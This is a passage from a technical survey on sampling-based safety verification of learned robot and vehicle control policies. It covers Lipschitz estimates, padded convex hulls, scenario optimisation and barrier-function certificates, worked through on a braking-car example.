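Some methods avoid the closed loop by applying the same actions to both trajectories, so the bound doesn't include the policy's reactions. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) does this because the constant of the closed loop is "difficult to capture". Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, do the same for a simulated drone race with twelve state variables, and also replace the Lipschitz bound on the dynamics with a measurement. They sample pairs of nearby starts, run the policy from the first start, replay the same actions from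 the second, and record the largest distance between paired trajectories at each step. They convert this distance into a possible loss of margin and subtract it from the first rollout's margin.

This gives much larger safe neighbourhoods, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic again, because a new pair may drift further apart than any sampled pair. It also shows only that some sequence of actions is safe from the neighbouring start, but the policy would react to the different state and choose other actions. Smith and colleagues' second, local check runs the policy itself from every sampled start.

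Barrier functions are certificates checked one step at a time, so they avoid the power of T. In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), the constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate each appear only once in the extra margin needed at each grid point.

### Where the dynamics jump

If a robot's foot can either clear a step by a millimetre or catch on it, two almost identical starting states can lead to very different outcomes, and no finite L covers both. Simulators often model contact with abrupt changes like this. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) explains that in hard contact models, a force appears only when two bodies touch, and friction reverses abruptly when the direction of sliding changes. Soft contact models replace these jumps with steep slopes, which makes them somewhat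 less physically accurate. A finite L then exists, but it may be very large.

Measuring slopes at the sampled starting states does not reveal a nearby jump. *DiffContact* (2026), which develops gradients for training legged robots, notes that the exact derivative describes changes within the current pattern of contacts and gives no first-order information about neighbouring patterns. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action from a discrete list can also create jumps, even if the physics is smooth, because a tiny change of state can switch its choice from "brake" to "coast".

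A tester who knows only how densely the sampled starting states cover the region must assume some smoothness. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* that without such an assumption, one can construct problems that require arbitrarily many samples.

### Estimates of L that are too low

Computing the exact L is NP-hard even for a neural network on its own, so no known method is fast on all large networks. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound, but Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, describe it as loose and overly pessimistic. Another option is to run the system from many pairs of starts and take the largest slope observed, but this can underestimate L.

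The largest observed slope is a lower bound on the true L, but the proof needs an upper bound. Suppose that between 19.00 and 19.01 m/s, the car's policy brakes less the closer the speed is to 19.005 m/s, where it doesn't brake at all. A car that starts at exactly 19.005 m/s never slows down, so it crashes from every gap in the region. None of the 2,256 cars on the grid ever has a speed between 19.00 and 19.01 m/s, so they all stop safely, and the slopes between neighbouring starts stay below 5. With L estimated at 5, the check wrongly certifies the region as safe. The true L is at least 10,000, because the final gap drops by 50 m when the starting speed changes by 0.005 m/s. Estimating L from the samples assumes that the final gap doesn't change sharply between them, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

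*TAIL-Safe* (2026), a safety monitor for robot policies, makes this mistake. It sets a bound of 2.5 on the Lipschitz constant of its learned safety score. The paper tested 10,000 random state-action pairs with small perturbations, found a largest slope of 2.31 and concluded that this confirmed the bound. However, the true constant could still be 3 or 300. Any guarantee has to come from the network's spectral normalisation, a training technique that limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

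The error of sampled estimates depends on the network. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares a sampling estimator called CLEVER with a method that computes guaranteed bounds. CLEVER's values were almost always too low, but only by about 1% on average. For one network, CLEVER gave about 127 at one point in training and less than 4 at all others, and only the guaranteed method could determine whether the jump was real. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) found that the absolute errors of other estimators grew during training. An estimator's accuracy on a barely trained network may therefore not hold for the finished one.

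A common remedy is to multiply the largest observed slope by a safety factor. DeepNNC does this, and Zhang and colleagues prove that its results are sound no matter when the user stops it. Their proof assumes that the inflated estimate is at least the true constant, which they show only in the limit of infinitely many samples. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) includes a test function that other researchers designed to make this kind of inflation provably fail. A safety factor would easily correct CLEVER's typical error of 1%, but the car's narrow band would require a factor of about 2,000.

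Lew and colleagues show what sampling needs to provide a real guarantee. A network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and set negative ones to zero, divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each. If at least one random sample falls in every piece, the largest slope found at the samples is the true L. If there are N pieces and the smallest fills a share λ of the region, the probability that M samples miss at least one piece is at most N(1−λ)ᴹ. For 1,000 pieces and a smallest share of one millionth, 95% confidence requires about 9.9 million samples. The tester must also know N and λ, and finding them may require the formal methods that sampling was meant to replace.

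In their experiment with a neural controller, Lew and colleagues set L to 1 because the closed loop is stable. With this value, about 1,400 samples are enough for their estimate, a padded convex hull, to contain the reachable set with probability 99.99%. But stability only means that differences die out eventually, and they may grow first. If L were 2, the same formula would require about 2,900 samples.

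### Disturbances, noise and memory

The margin argument assumes that the start state determines the whole rollout, which is false when disturbances such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice can occur. Curcio and colleagues' training loop for the cart-pole and quadrotor draws many start states, keeps a small representative set, and pairs each start in the set with one random disturbance signal. The starts are well spread, but each is simulated with only one of the many disturbances that could occur.

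Covering the disturbances with a grid is impractical. A disturbance with one number per step adds 50 dimensions to the braking car's two, so 48 points per axis would require about 10⁸⁷ runs. The tester could instead bound the disturbances' effect, as *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) does for differences between two sequences of actions. In that bound, each difference grows by the Lipschitz factor at every step after it enters. With a factor of 1.1, disturbances that shift the state by at most 1 mm per step could add up to 138 m after 100 steps. The binomial check avoids this difficulty by drawing the disturbances at random.

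With observation noise, the state the policy acts on can differ from the system's true state. For example, suppose a policy starts braking when the measured gap to an obstacle falls to v²/8 + 1 metres, where v is the car's speed in m/s. With a perfect sensor, a car at 20 m/s starts braking at 51 m and stops a metre short of the obstacle. If the sensor reads 2 m too long, the car starts braking at 49 m and crashes. Rollouts with perfect readings would never include this crash, however densely the starting states covered the region.

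In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for an underwater vehicle, whose measured path can look clear while its real path ends in a collision. They begin with a box of possible true states around the measurement and compute an enclosure of all trajectories that start in it, whereas a single rollout checks only one of these trajectories.

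Policies with memory add another part to the state. A recurrent policy carries a list of numbers from step to step and chooses its action using both this list and the latest observation. Dreamer V3, one of the algorithms Young and Pugeault tested, produces recurrent policies. Two cars with the same gap and speed may then act differently because their earlier observations differed. If the policy always starts with a blank memory, both in the test and in use, covering the start states is still enough. If it has already been driving for ten minutes when the obstacle appears, the tester also has to cover the possible memories, each of which may consist of hundreds of numbers. Letting the policy drive for a while before each test produces realistic memories, but only a sample of them.

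## Estimating the reachable set from samples

A safety margin measures a run against one safe region. The tester can instead use the runs to estimate the reachable set and then compare the estimate with the safe region. If the safe region changes, for example because a second obstacle appears on the road, the tester can check the existing estimate against the new region without new runs.

Every sampled end state is reachable, but the samples alone always underestimate the reachable set. Some methods enlarge the sampled set until it contains every reachable state. Others leave out a few reachable states and bound the probability that the system ends in one of them.

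### A padded convex hull

Lew and colleagues call their method ε-RANDUP. The ε in the name is a padding distance, written ρ here because ε already stands for the tolerance. (In the previous section, ρ was the covering radius of the starts.) A check of a policy at time t goes as follows:

1. Choose the number of starts M and the padding ρ.
2. Draw M starts independently from the start region S₀.
3. Run the policy from each start and record the state at time t.
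4. Take the convex hull of these states. In two dimensions, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.
5. Add every point that lies within ρ of the hull.
6. Test whether the padded hull lies inside the safe region.

The same runs can be used to estimate the reachable set at every time step up to the horizon. For the braking car, only the final gap matters, so the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest sampled gap. Padding extends this interval by ρ at both ends, so the policy passes if the smallest sampled gap is at least ρ.

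Lew and colleagues prove how many starts this takes. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- L is a Lipschitz constant of the map from the start to the state at time t.
- For every point on the boundary of S₀, a random start lands within ρ/(2L) of it with probability at least Λ.
- Every state on the boundary of the reachable set comes from a start on the boundary of S₀.

The padded hull then contains the whole reachable set with probability at least 1−δ, where

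δ = D · (1−Λ)ᴹ

and D is the covering number of the boundary of S₀, the number of balls of radius ρ/(2L) needed to cover it.

The formula follows from bounding the chance that some ball contains no sampled start. A given ball is still empty after M draws with probability at most (1−Λ)ᴹ, so the chance that any of the D balls is empty is at most D(1−Λ)ᴹ. If none is empty, every start on the boundary shares a ball with a sampled start. Each ball has radius ρ/(2L), so the two starts are at most ρ/L apart and their end states are at most ρ apart. The padded hull therefore contains the whole boundary of the reachable set and, because it is convex, everything inside that boundary. Whether any ball is empty depends only on the sampled starts, so a sample with no empty balls works for all time steps, as long as L and the boundary assumption hold for each of them.

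Solving for M gives roughly ln(D/δ)/Λ. The covering number D has little effect on M because it appears inside a logarithm. M is large mainly because of the factor 1/Λ, since a random start rarely lands in any one small neighbourhood.

For the braking car with 1 m of padding and L = 5.1, the balls have a radius of 0.098. The edge of the start region is 80 units long, so 408 balls cover it. If the tester draws starts uniformly from the whole region, the balls at the corners are the hardest to hit because only a quarter of each lies inside the region. The table gives the number of starts needed for 95% confidence.

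| Where the starts come from | Balls to cover (D) | Chance of hitting a neighbourhood (Λ) | Starts by the theorem | Starts that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 408 | 0.0000189 | 480,000 | 12,000 |
| Edge only | 408 | 0.00245 | 3,700 | 200 |

The last column uses the formula for the final gap, which a tester would not normally have. With 1 m of padding, the estimate contains the whole reachable set once one sampled gap is below 0 m and another is above 68 m. The theorem requires far more starts because it assumes that the system stretches distances by the full factor L everywhere and in every direction.

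*Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (2023) notes that earlier error bounds do not explain how well such estimates work in experiments, and derives tighter bounds for start sets with smooth boundaries. A circle shows why smoothness helps. With radius R and neighbouring points a distance s apart, the straight line between two neighbours misses the arc by only about s²/(8R), so halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. These bounds do not apply to the car's start region because it has corners, and the most dangerous start is at one of them.

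Spacing the starts evenly avoids the uneven gaps that random sampling leaves. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) shows that, for the systems it studies, padding the estimate by L times the covering radius of the samples is enough to contain the reachable set. For the car with its initial speed capped at 19.5 m/s, 136 evenly spaced starts along the edge are enough to prove the region safe, compared with 2,256 for the grid over the whole region. This proof requires the boundary assumption but no confidence level.

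### When the edge is enough

In continuous time, if the closed loop has a finite Lipschitz constant, trajectories from different starting states never meet. Trajectories that start on the edge of the region therefore continue to enclose those that start inside it. Lew and colleagues give a more general sufficient condition, that the map from starting states to end states sends open sets to open sets.

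The tester still has to check the whole hull, not just the end states of runs from the edge of the start region. Those end states can all be safe and still surround an obstacle, and runs from the middle of the region will hit it.

In discrete time, a policy can violate the boundary assumption. For example, a policy might crash only from starts near 59 m and 10 m/s, in the middle of the region. All starts on the edge would stop safely, so the hull of their final gaps would contain no crashes. Short time steps usually prevent this. Suppose a simulator updates the state at each step by adding Δt times a rate of change, and this rate has Lipschitz constant K. Two different states then cannot lead to the same next state if K·Δt is below 1. With steps of 0.1 seconds, K must be below 10. A policy that switches abruptly between "brake" and "coast" has no finite K, so this condition cannot rule out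 the problem.

The braking car's trajectories merge because they all end at speed zero. The assumption still holds, since starting states on the edge alone produce every final gap from −1 m to 69 m.

If the assumption fails or the tester cannot verify it, the tester must sample starts from the whole region and cover all of it with balls. For the car, this raises D from 408 to about 21,000, and the theorem then requires about 690,000 starts.

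Sampling the boundary of the start region removes one dimension from the problem. For the car, this cuts the number of starts by a factor of 130, but the boundary of a quadrotor's twelve-dimensional start region still has eleven dimensions.

### Accuracy on a neural controller

Lew and colleagues tested the method on a system with linear dynamics and two state variables, position and speed. The controller was a neural network with two layers of five neurons. They ran the system for up to nine steps from a small square of starting states, and estimated the reachable set using 1,000 samples and a padding of 0.02. They treated the hull of a million runs as the true reachable set.

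One experiment compared the padded hull with ReachLP, a formal method that bounds the output of each layer of the network. ReachLP's sets are guaranteed to contain the reachable set, but they grew looser with every step. Splitting the starting square into 16 parts made them tighter but took much more computation. Both methods were accurate after five steps, but only the sampled estimates were still close to the true reachable set after nine. This is because a formal method carries the excess in each set into the next step, whereas a simulated run stays equally exact as it gets longer.

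Over long horizons, the guarantee holds up less well than the accuracy. The figure of 1,400 samples from the previous section applies to starts on the boundary and assumes that L is 1. After the first step, no controller of this system could achieve a smaller L, because the control input does not affect one combination of position and speed, and the dynamics carry over differences in that combination at full size. The assumed value therefore has no safety margin. On a long horizon L can be enormous, as shown above, and the guarantee then needs an impractical number of starts even if the hull is accurate.

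The comparison also included a kernel method. It fits a function to the end states and estimates the reachable set as the region where that function is high, so the estimate can have any shape. This method was less accurate than the padded hull and much slower.

The last competitor was *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), which encloses the sampled states in a ball. It is designed for continuous-time systems whose start region is also a ball. GoTube runs the system from the centre of the start region and from random points on its surface. At each chosen time, it measures the largest distance between a sampled state and the state that started at the centre, then multiplies this distance by a factor such as 1.1 to get the radius of the enclosing ball. Around each sampled start, it then calculates a cap, a patch of the start region's surface from which runs should also end inside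 the enclosing ball. A cap is large if the sampled run ended well inside the enclosing ball and nearby runs stay close together. GoTube adds samples until the caps cover enough of the surface for the desired confidence.

In one experiment, with a simulated car whose runs diverge chaotically, the enclosures of three formal tools blew up after about 20 seconds. GoTube's enclosure stayed tight beyond 40 seconds, at 99% confidence, with 20,000 samples and an hour of computing. However, GoTube sizes its caps using Lipschitz constants estimated from the samples. A narrow band of bad behaviour that no sample hits, like the one at 19.005 m/s in the previous section, could make the caps too large.

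Lew and colleagues replaced the hull in their own program with a ball. The ball was about as quick to compute but gave a clearly looser estimate of the reachable set. They did not test GoTube's procedure for choosing the number of samples.

The padded hull can also be computed quickly enough to use while a robot moves. Lew and colleagues built it into the controller of a free-floating robot on a slightly tilted table, where the robot's mass was uncertain, between 10 and 18 kg. The controller replanned ten times per second with 1,000 samples and avoided all obstacles, while a version that ignored the uncertainty hit one. *TubeDAgger* (2025) uses GoTube during training to enclose the states that a learned expert policy visits, so that the expert intervenes less often.

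### Sets that contain most of the probability

The scenario approach does not need L. The tester draws N starts from a stated distribution, along with any disturbances, and runs the policy from each. An optimiser then finds the smallest set of a chosen shape, such as an ellipsoid, that contains all N end states. Suppose q numbers describe the shape and the optimisation problem is convex, which means that any local optimum is also the global one. Then

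N ≥ (1.58/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + q)

samples are enough to claim, with confidence 1−δ, that a new run ends outside the set with probability at most ε. (The constant is e/(e−1), where e is Euler's number.)

This works because only a few samples determine the set, and the rest could be removed without changing it. In a convex problem, there are at most q such determining samples. A new end state falls outside the set only if it would have been one of them, had it been in the sample. Since the new run is sampled in the same way as the N earlier ones, the average probability of this is at most q/(N+1).

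In *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, Devonport and Arcak applied the approach to a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up. The model has six state variables and twelve parameters that depend on the user's weight. For a tolerance of 5% and a δ of one in a billion, fitting an ellipsoid takes 1,510 runs. An ellipsoid aligned with the axes takes 1,036 because it has fewer adjustable numbers. The uncertain parameters add no runs, because the formula counts only the numbers that describe the set. Using 46,052 further runs, they estimated that the general ellipsoids contained 99.3–99.7% of the end states.

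The difference in the number of runs needed grows quickly with dimension. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, an ellipsoid takes about 14,700 runs at a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence. If each variable starts in an interval of length 1 and L is 1, a padded hull with ρ = 0.1 would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ runs starting on the boundary.

A scenario set takes less computation because it may leave out reachable states. Devonport and Arcak say that theirs is not guaranteed to over-approximate the reachable set. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that the missing part of the reachable set can have a tiny probability and still lie far from the estimate.

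In the braking car example, about 4,740 random starts let the tester claim with 95% confidence that the interval from the smallest to the largest final gap contains 99.9% of the probability. (The general formula gives 7,904, but a direct calculation is possible for an interval.) There is a 30% chance that no car in the sample crashes, in which case the interval lies entirely in the safe region. The tester then correctly concludes that the failure probability is at most 0.001, but the estimate leaves out all the crashes. With 3,700 starts on the edge and 1 m of padding, the estimate extends to −1 m with a probability of at least 95%, and the policy correctly fails the test.

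For a single safe region fixed in advance, the scenario set has no advantage over counting failures, which gives the same bound after 2,995 runs without a failure. But the scenario set's bound holds for every safe region that contains the set, including regions chosen after the runs.

Each set also describes only one moment. Devonport and Arcak computed ellipsoids at three times during the 3.5 seconds it takes to stand up. If each misses up to 5% of the probability, up to 15% of the runs could lie outside at least one of them, and the times in between are unchecked. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, instead treat each whole trajectory as one sample. They fit the sets for all time steps together and bound the probability that a new trajectory leaves any of these sets. They also calculate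 how much this bound weakens if the distribution changes by a given amount after the test.

### False alarms from convex shapes

The convex hull of safe states can contain unsafe ones. If a policy steers some cars to the left of an obstacle and others to the right, the hull of their positions covers the obstacle. The policy then fails the test even though no car crashes. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the hull of the true reachable set also covers the obstacle.

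If the safe region is convex, as the region defined by g ≥ 0 is, only the padding can cause false alarms. With its speed capped at 19.5 m/s, the braking car always stops at least 1.47 m short of the obstacle, so the check always passes with 1 m of padding but can raise a false alarm with 2 m.

Lew and Pavone (2020) argue in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* that convex estimates are good enough for many path planners, which already simplify obstacles into convex constraints. When a convex estimate is not good enough, the tester can split the start region and build a separate hull for each part, so that cars that go left and cars that go right no longer share a hull. The tester can also put a ball of radius ρ around each sampled end state and use the union of these balls. This union follows the shape of the reachable set, but the samples must cover the interior as well as the boundary.

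Scenario sets can also take other shapes. Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, divide the state space into cells and keep every cell that contains an end state. They calculate the tolerance after the runs, from the number of samples that the set depends on, which is one per occupied cell. On the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system with two state variables, 1,000 runs occupied 67 cells. At a δ of one in a billion, these cells were guaranteed to miss at most 25% of the probability. In a larger test, they missed about 0.003%. With 5,000 runs, the guaranteed limit fell to 7.8%.

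Fresh runs give a much better bound for such a set. The tester fixes the set, draws new starts, and computes the exact binomial bound from the number of runs that end outside the set. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) applies this method to reachable sets. If 1,000 fresh runs all ended inside the 67 cells, the bound at the same δ would be about 2% instead of 25%. The bound does not depend on the set's shape or how the set was produced.

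Conformal prediction, a third way to get a probability bound, uses fresh runs to resize a given set until it contains a chosen share of them. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared it with counting and scenario optimisation. To use the number of runs that ended outside the set in conformal prediction, they had to correct for every number that could have occurred. For an ellipsoid around the Duffing oscillator's end states, 1,500 fresh runs gave an average bound of 2.3% by counting and 2.8% by conformal prediction. They recommend counting when the set already exists and scenario optimisation when the tester also has to find it. Conformal prediction is useful mainly for repairing a poor estimate.

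### Pushing samples outwards

Most random runs end inside the hull of the earlier ones and add nothing to the estimate. Lew and Pavone therefore move the starts so that the end states spread outwards:

1. Run the policy from M random starts and find the centre of the end states.
2. For each start, calculate the direction of change that moves its end state away from the centre fastest.
3. Shift the start a small distance in that direction. If it leaves the start region, move it back to the nearest point inside.
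4. Run the policy again and add the new end states to the hull.

This method is called adversarial sampling, after the attacks that make small changes to an image to fool a neural network. For a braking car that stops close to the obstacle, the direction in step 2 is towards a shorter gap and a higher speed. Repeated steps lead to the corner at 49 m and 20 m/s, where the car crashes.

In tests, one round of adversarial steps covered clearly more of the reachable set than random sampling. The test on a simulated spacecraft with 13 state variables used only 100 starting points and one round, because further rounds added little. Solving a planning problem with these estimates took 0.9 seconds on a laptop.

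Step 2 needs the gradient of the end state with respect to the start. A black-box simulator doesn't provide it, and approximating it takes at least one extra run per start variable. The steps also follow the local slope, so they can stop at the nearest peak and miss a more distant one. For example, the slope at a start of 18 m/s doesn't show that the policy stops braking at 19.005 m/s.

Adding adversarial runs to a padded hull does not weaken its guarantee. The theorem still applies to the original random starts, and the extra states are all reachable, so they can only extend the hull towards that of the full reachable set. The bound for a scenario set assumes independent samples, so it may no longer hold once adversarial runs are added. The smallest ellipsoid around the larger sample may also leave out points that the original ellipsoid contained.

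Liu and colleagues measured how much adversarial sampling helps as the dimension grows. They estimated reachable sets for simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables. From the rates at which the errors fell, one can calculate how many times as many samples it takes to halve the error:

| State variables | Random sampling | Adversarial sampling |
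|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

Liu and colleagues say that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Their results look somewhat better than that, because adversarial sampling made the error fall at a faster rate in every dimension they tested. It still needed many more samples as the number of links increased.

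For random sampling, they prove that this growth is unavoidable. If the start set has n dimensions and the volume of a ball of radius R, and the tester wants to recover the reachable set to within a distance r, the number of samples must grow like

(e^(KT) · R/r)ⁿ

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the rate of change and T is the length of the run. With fewer samples, every possible estimator fails on at least one system in the class. For twelve state variables, an accuracy of a tenth of R and 95% confidence, their lower bound is about 280 million samples even if the dynamics do not stretch distances at all.

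This is a worst-case bound for estimating the reachable set itself, including any holes and separate pieces. Estimating only the convex hull of a smooth set may require far fewer samples. The proof also does not cover adversarial sampling, which uses earlier results to choose each new starting point.

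## Certificates checked on sampled states

Estimating a reachable set requires following the system through time, which a certificate avoids. A certificate is a function of the state. If it meets a few conditions, each about a single state or a single step, no run can become unsafe. Proving the conditions for every state requires the system's equations, but checking them on sampled states requires only a simulator. The sampled check scales well to large systems, but it provides a weaker guarantee than it appears to.

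### How a barrier function proves safety

The most common certificate is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. It has to meet three conditions:

- Every start state has B(s) ≥ 0.
- Every unsafe state has B(s) < 0.
- Every step from a state s to the next state s′ satisfies B(s′) ≥ σ · B(s), where σ is a fixed number that is not negative.

By the third condition, every step from a state with B ≥ 0 leads to another state with B ≥ 0. A run starts in a state with B ≥ 0, so all its later states also have B ≥ 0. Unsafe states have B < 0, so the run never reaches one, however long the run is.

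For the braking car with its initial speed capped at 19.5 m/s, B(g, v) = g − v²/8 is a barrier function. In one step of 0.1 seconds, the car travels 0.1v − 0.02 metres and loses 0.4 m/s, so g and v²/8 fall by the same amount and B stays constant. This satisfies the third condition with σ = 1. B is negative whenever the gap is negative, and its smallest value at any start is about 1.5. This proves the capped region safe without any rollouts. Without the cap, the first condition fails only in the corner from which cars crash.

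This B came from the formula for the stopping distance, but nobody has such a formula for a neural policy. Researchers instead choose a template with adjustable coefficients, such as all quadratic functions of the state, and use an optimiser to search for coefficients that work. The template has to be flexible enough to include a function that works. No linear function works for the capped region, because B ≥ 0 would then describe a half-plane. Any half-plane that contains the whole run from 49 m at 19.5 m/s, but no unsafe state, also contains the state 17 m at 19.5 m/s, from which the car crashes.

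### The scenario bound

A sampled search for a barrier function goes as follows:

1. Choose a template with d coefficients.
2. Draw N states independently from a stated distribution and run the policy for one step from each.
3. Find coefficients for which every sampled state meets whichever of the three conditions apply to it.

With confidence 1−δ, a new state drawn from the same distribution then violates the conditions with probability at most ε, provided that

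N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d)

This is the scenario bound used above for reachable sets, with a slightly larger constant. The bound applies only to convex problems, which is why the third condition has the form B(s′) ≥ σ · B(s). If B is linear in its coefficients, this inequality is too, and step 3 becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many samples.

The optimiser may also discard k samples whose conditions it cannot meet. Xue, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, use the version of the bound that allows for this:

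C(k+d−1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

With one coefficient, this is the exact binomial bound for k failures. Each additional coefficient gives the optimiser more freedom to fit the sample, so it takes more samples to rule out a fit due to chance. The table shows how many samples are needed for ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence when none are discarded.

| Template | Coefficients (d) | Samples by the simple formula | Samples by the exact formula |
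|---|---|---|---|
| A single threshold | 1 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Quadratic, 2 state variables | 6 | 18,000 | 10,500 |
| Linear, 12 state variables | 13 | 32,000 | 19,400 |
| Quadratic, 12 state variables | 91 | 188,000 | 107,000 |

As with scenario sets, the dimension of the state matters only because it affects the number of coefficients, and the tester needs no Lipschitz constant. Each sample here is a single step instead of a whole run.

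A neural network is not linear in its weights, so the bound does not apply to a barrier function that is a fully trainable network. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives an alternative for more general templates, based on a measure of complexity called the VC dimension. It needs many more samples, about 340,000 instead of 18,000 even for the quadratic template with six coefficients. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) use a version of the scenario approach for non-convex problems, which also works without a Lipschitz constant.

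### Why most states are not enough

A condition that holds on all but a fraction ε of the states does not by itself guarantee that any particular run is safe, because a run visits many states and the policy may lead it to states where the condition fails.

Suppose the car's policy releases the brake whenever the speed is below 0.02 m/s, and the car then creeps forward in small jerks. If the tester samples speeds uniformly up to 19.5 m/s, only about 0.1% of the states are in this range. The function g − v²/8 meets all three conditions on the rest. But every car slows to a standstill, so it reaches these low-speed states and eventually creeps into the obstacle.

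A per-state guarantee applies to a state drawn at random from the sampling distribution, while a per-trajectory guarantee applies to a whole run from a random start. The tester can derive the second from the first by sampling states that the policy visits, for example by running it from a random start and keeping the state at one randomly chosen step. The probability that a run meets an exception is then at most ε times the number of states it visits. For runs of 50 steps, a tolerance of 0.001 per run requires ε to be about 0.00002 per state. With the quadratic template, that takes roughly 900,000 samples, each from its own run. Counting failures gives the same guarantee after 2,995 runs without a failure.

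Wu and colleagues' guarantee is explicitly per state. Their systems have random disturbances, so the guarantee has two tolerances: for at least a share 1−α₁ of the states, the next state is safe with probability at least 1−α₂. They get this by bounding the probability that a random state and a random disturbance together violate the conditions. The bound is α₁α₂, so states that fail with probability above α₂ can make up at most a share α₁, because a larger share would push the joint probability above the bound. With both tolerances at 1%, 95% confidence and seven decision variables, the guarantee requires about 200,000 samples.

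Wu and colleagues propose renewing the guarantee at every step while the system runs. They acknowledge that this does not make every trajectory safe, which they consider infeasible for a black-box stochastic system. They argue that it still provides step-by-step assurance, because a state's safety depends on where it is, not on how often the system visits it. This is true, but 1−α₁ is a share of the region's volume, not the probability that a running system is currently in one of the good states, as the creeping car shows. Even a system that never met an exception could have a 1% chance of failing at each step, and so a 61% chance of surviving 50 steps.

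Xue and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling only the first condition, the one on start states. They prove the other two, on unsafe states and on transitions, for all states, using the system's equations and interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of values instead of single numbers. Only start states can then be exceptions, and each run has just one start state. With confidence 1−δ, at least a share 1−ε of the starts lead to runs that stay safe forever. For the uncapped braking car, the last two conditions follow from algebra, and the first fails only for the 0.025% of starts that crash. To use this method, the tester needs equations for the system, including the policy.

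### PAS: whole runs as samples

Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, combine barrier functions with a black-box simulator and get a guarantee per trajectory, because each of their samples is a whole run. Their method, whose name stands for "probably approximate safety", works as follows:

1. Run the policy N times from random starts. The simulator reports a cost at each step, such as 10 for every step in an unsafe area.
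2. Add up the costs of each run, giving later steps less weight, and discard the k runs whose total exceeds a threshold.
3. Fit a linear function B to the remaining runs, aiming to make every step from a state with B ≥ 0 lead to another such state.
4. Calculate the tolerance:

ε = (1/N) · [ k + ln(1/δ) + √( ln²(1/δ) + 2k ln(1/δ) ) ]

Singh and Easwaran tested it on three tasks: steering around an unsafe area to a goal, driving an underpowered car up a hill without backing up too far, and balancing a pole without moving the cart too far. For each task they trained one policy for longer and stopped another early. With 10,000 runs and 99.999% confidence, the lower bounds on the probability of staying within the cost threshold were:

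| Task | Longer training | Shorter training |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 99.7% | 33.3% |
| Mountain car | 82.4% | 30.3% |
| CartPole | 98.4% | 14.1% |

These numbers don't depend on the barrier function, because the formula for ε contains only N, k and δ, and k is a count of bad runs. The 82.4% figure implies that about 1,560 of the 10,000 mountain-car runs exceeded the threshold. The exact binomial bound would be slightly tighter. After 10,000 runs with no violation, it limits the failure probability to 0.12%, whereas the PAS formula gives 0.23%.

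The fitted function is also not a barrier in the usual sense, because PAS drops the condition on unsafe states. It assumes that the tester does not know those states in advance. Without that condition, even the constant function B = 1 qualifies. In the experiments, the regions with B ≥ 0 overlapped the unsafe areas for all six policies. For the longer-trained navigation policy, 2,431 of the states collected in the region were unsafe.

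Singh and Easwaran set the cost threshold at 20 for these results, with a cost of 10 per unsafe step in the first two tasks and 5 in CartPole. A run could therefore spend two steps in the unsafe area, or four in CartPole, and still count as safe. To certify that the system never leaves the safe region, the tester would have to discard every run with any cost.

### Two barriers and a second round of training

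The successor to PAS, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026), uses the barriers to choose where to train the policy further. It fits two linear functions instead of one. The first marks out a strict region that the method treats as safe, and the second marks out a looser region around it. Prashant and Easwaran call the states between the two "tentatively unsafe".

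Their policies see camera images, which are too large for a linear barrier to be useful. They therefore train a variational autoencoder on the images that the policy encounters. This neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such lists back into images. The barriers apply to these lists. To find relevant situations, they pick points between the two barriers, generate images from these points and their close neighbours, and look up which start states led to such situations. The policy then continues training from those starts. If the simulator allows it, an expert can instead place the agent directly in a generated situation.

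The experiments used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole. Each policy trained for 100,000 episodes, then the barriers were fitted to 1,000 runs, and then the policy trained for another 100,000 episodes. The table gives the reported lower and upper bounds on the probability of violating the safety constraints, with δ = 0.001. Curriculum adversarial training, the closest competitor, makes the training conditions progressively harder.

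| Task | After the first round | Second round with barriers | Second round of ordinary training | Curriculum adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% | 9–24% |
| CartPole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% | 10–19% |

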